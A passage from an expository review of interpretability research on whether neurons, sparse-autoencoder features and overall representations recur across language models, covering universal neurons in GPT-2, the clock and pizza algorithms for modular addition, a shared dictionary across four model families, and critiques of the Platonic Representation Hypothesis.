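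In Pythia-160M, common features matched much more closely than rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.96 for the most common and 0.51 for the rarest. Stecher and colleagues matched separately trained dictionaries from one checkpoint to the next, so this is a further reason to doubt the short lifetimes they found for narrow features.

### What it means to compare two networks

Cosine similarity works for two dictionaries fitted to one network because both describe the same space. Two networks have different spaces, even if they have the same architecture. Imagine copying a network and rotating one layer's activations at random, as Bau and colleagues did, then letting the next layer undo the rotation. Whether the copy has "the same features" depends on the unit of comparison:

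| What someone compares | Agreement with the rotated copy |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Complete |
| Distances between the activations for different inputs | Complete |
| Features, by the tokens on which they are active | Complete, if the autoencoder makes the same choices both times |
| Features, by the cosine similarity of their directions | Almost none |
| Single neurons in that layer | Almost none |

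Individual neurons are the strictest unit for testing whether features recur. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their seed. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activity correlated most with it over 100 million tokens. They subtracted from each correlation the best one found after randomly rotating the other copy's neurons, then averaged the differences. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) scored above 0.5, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

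Gurnee and colleagues say there is "no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal, so these percentages partly reflect the choice of 0.5. The neurons that passed usually had a clear meaning, such as one that was active when the previous token contained a comma. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows such neurons through training. Their share rose from under 5% at step 100,000 to nearly 6% at step 300,000, and most neurons that had counterparts kept them. Step 100,000 is too late to show when the neurons began to converge.

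Networks can represent the same features even when few individual neurons recur across them, since a network can spread a feature over many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same axes within them. This resembles the result for unstable autoencoder features, except that here the networks themselves differ.

### The same task with different algorithms

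Two networks can also represent their inputs the same way but compute with them differently. The best-known example is modular addition, as on a clock where 9 + 5 gives 2. Small transformers learn to place each number a on a circle, at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w sets the spacing.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two ways to continue. In the *clock* algorithm, the network multiplies the coordinates of the two points, which adds their angles. The score for an answer c is then proportional to

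cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the right answer. In the *pizza* algorithm, the network averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of the midpoint depends on the sum, but its distance from the centre depends on the difference. The next layer doubles the angle, and the score becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

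The extra factor distinguishes the algorithms. On a 12-hour dial, 5 + 5, 4 + 6, 3 + 7 and 2 + 8 all give 10, but the factor is 1, 0.87, 0.5 and 0 respectively. The numbers 2 and 8 lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the dial and has no direction. Real networks use several circles with different spacings, so another circle can provide a direction when one has none. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that researchers found the pizza algorithm in transformers with constant attention, where the weight given to each token does not depend on the input.

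Both algorithms can get every sum right, and a probe would find the same circles in both, but the sizes of a network's scores can show which one it uses.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza algorithms are the same at a higher level. In one pizza network that adds numbers modulo 59, a neuron that is strongly active for some number is also active for the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Each cluster of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the right answer is the one candidate that appears in every cluster's set. Clock networks follow the same pattern, which is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Whether the two kinds of network use the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the comparison is.

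### One dictionary for several language models

Researchers can compare features across architectures by training a separate dictionary on each model and matching features that are active on the same inputs. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) note in *SharedSAE* that this method pairs only a minority of features. But separate dictionaries differ even when they are trained on the same network, so a low match rate doesn't show that the models differ.

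Ognev and colleagues instead trained one dictionary on four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, and training pushes all four to use the same features for the same text. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variation as separate dictionaries for each model. Its features' activities were also 1.8 times as strongly correlated between models as those of features matched after separate training.

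Joint training favours agreement, just as the joint extraction of interactions does, so the high correlations don't show that the models would agree without it. In a better test, Ognev and colleagues held out each of the four models in turn, froze the dictionary learned from the other three, and trained only a new encoder and decoder for the held-out model. Reconstruction averaged 98% of the level reached with a separate dictionary. A dictionary learned from three models therefore also suits a fourth, although training a new encoder and decoder allows a lot of adjustment. An untrained network would be a useful control here too.

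The features' effects on output are less consistent across the models than the text they respond to. Scores for how well a description fits a feature had correlations of around 0.9 between models, but scores for a feature's effect on the output had an average correlation of only 0.48. Two models may therefore have a feature that responds to the same text but affects their predictions differently.

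*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) compares lists of the inputs that most strongly activate a shared feature in different models. For 590 candidate features, the median overlap was 0.569, measured as the number of inputs in both lists divided by the number in at least one. For two lists of 50, this means about 36 shared inputs.

### Do representations converge as models grow?

The broadest claim of recurrence, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, concerns models' overall representations rather than individual neurons or features. Huh and colleagues proposed it in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that more capable models converge towards a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data and even type of input.

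The evidence comes mainly from comparing which inputs different models represent as similar. For each input, a researcher lists the inputs with the most similar activations in each of two models and measures how much the lists overlap. For example, the nearest neighbour of "canary" might be "robin" in both models. This method doesn't require matching neurons or features, and it works even when one model processes photographs and the other processes their captions. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap increases as models become more capable.

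In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) object that similarity scores can rise just because models get larger. Researchers often report the highest score among all pairs of layers, with one layer from each model. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304. If the scores were independent noise, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average in the first case and 3.5 in the second.

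To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs so that they no longer correspond between the models, and calculate the scores that arise by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence disappears for measures that compare the overall arrangement of the activations. Inputs still tend to have the same neighbours in different models, but the agreement in distances to those neighbours disappears. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the weaker claim that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other.

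Agreement on nearest neighbours is much weaker than agreement on distances. Suppose one model places "canary", "robin" and "salmon" at positions 0, 1 and 5 along a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 50. Each word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the second places the salmon much farther from the two birds.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the original hypothesis claims a very strong form of agreement, while its evidence concerns neighbours, which is close to the weakest form. They also show that correcting for the choice of the best pair of layers can by itself remove the trend in overall similarity, so the loss of that trend is not evidence against global convergence. They regard global convergence as an open question.

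*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that even if models do converge, this doesn't show that they converge on a single underlying reality, and that some of the alignment may come from spurious correlations. Overlapping training text could also produce some of the agreement, as it could for shared interactions.

Even if networks do agree on which inputs are neighbours, this is weak evidence that they share individual concepts. Rotating a network's activations leaves each input's neighbours unchanged, but almost none of the neurons match the originals. Two autoencoders can also divide the same arrangement of activations into different features, so researchers may extract different concepts from networks that have converged.
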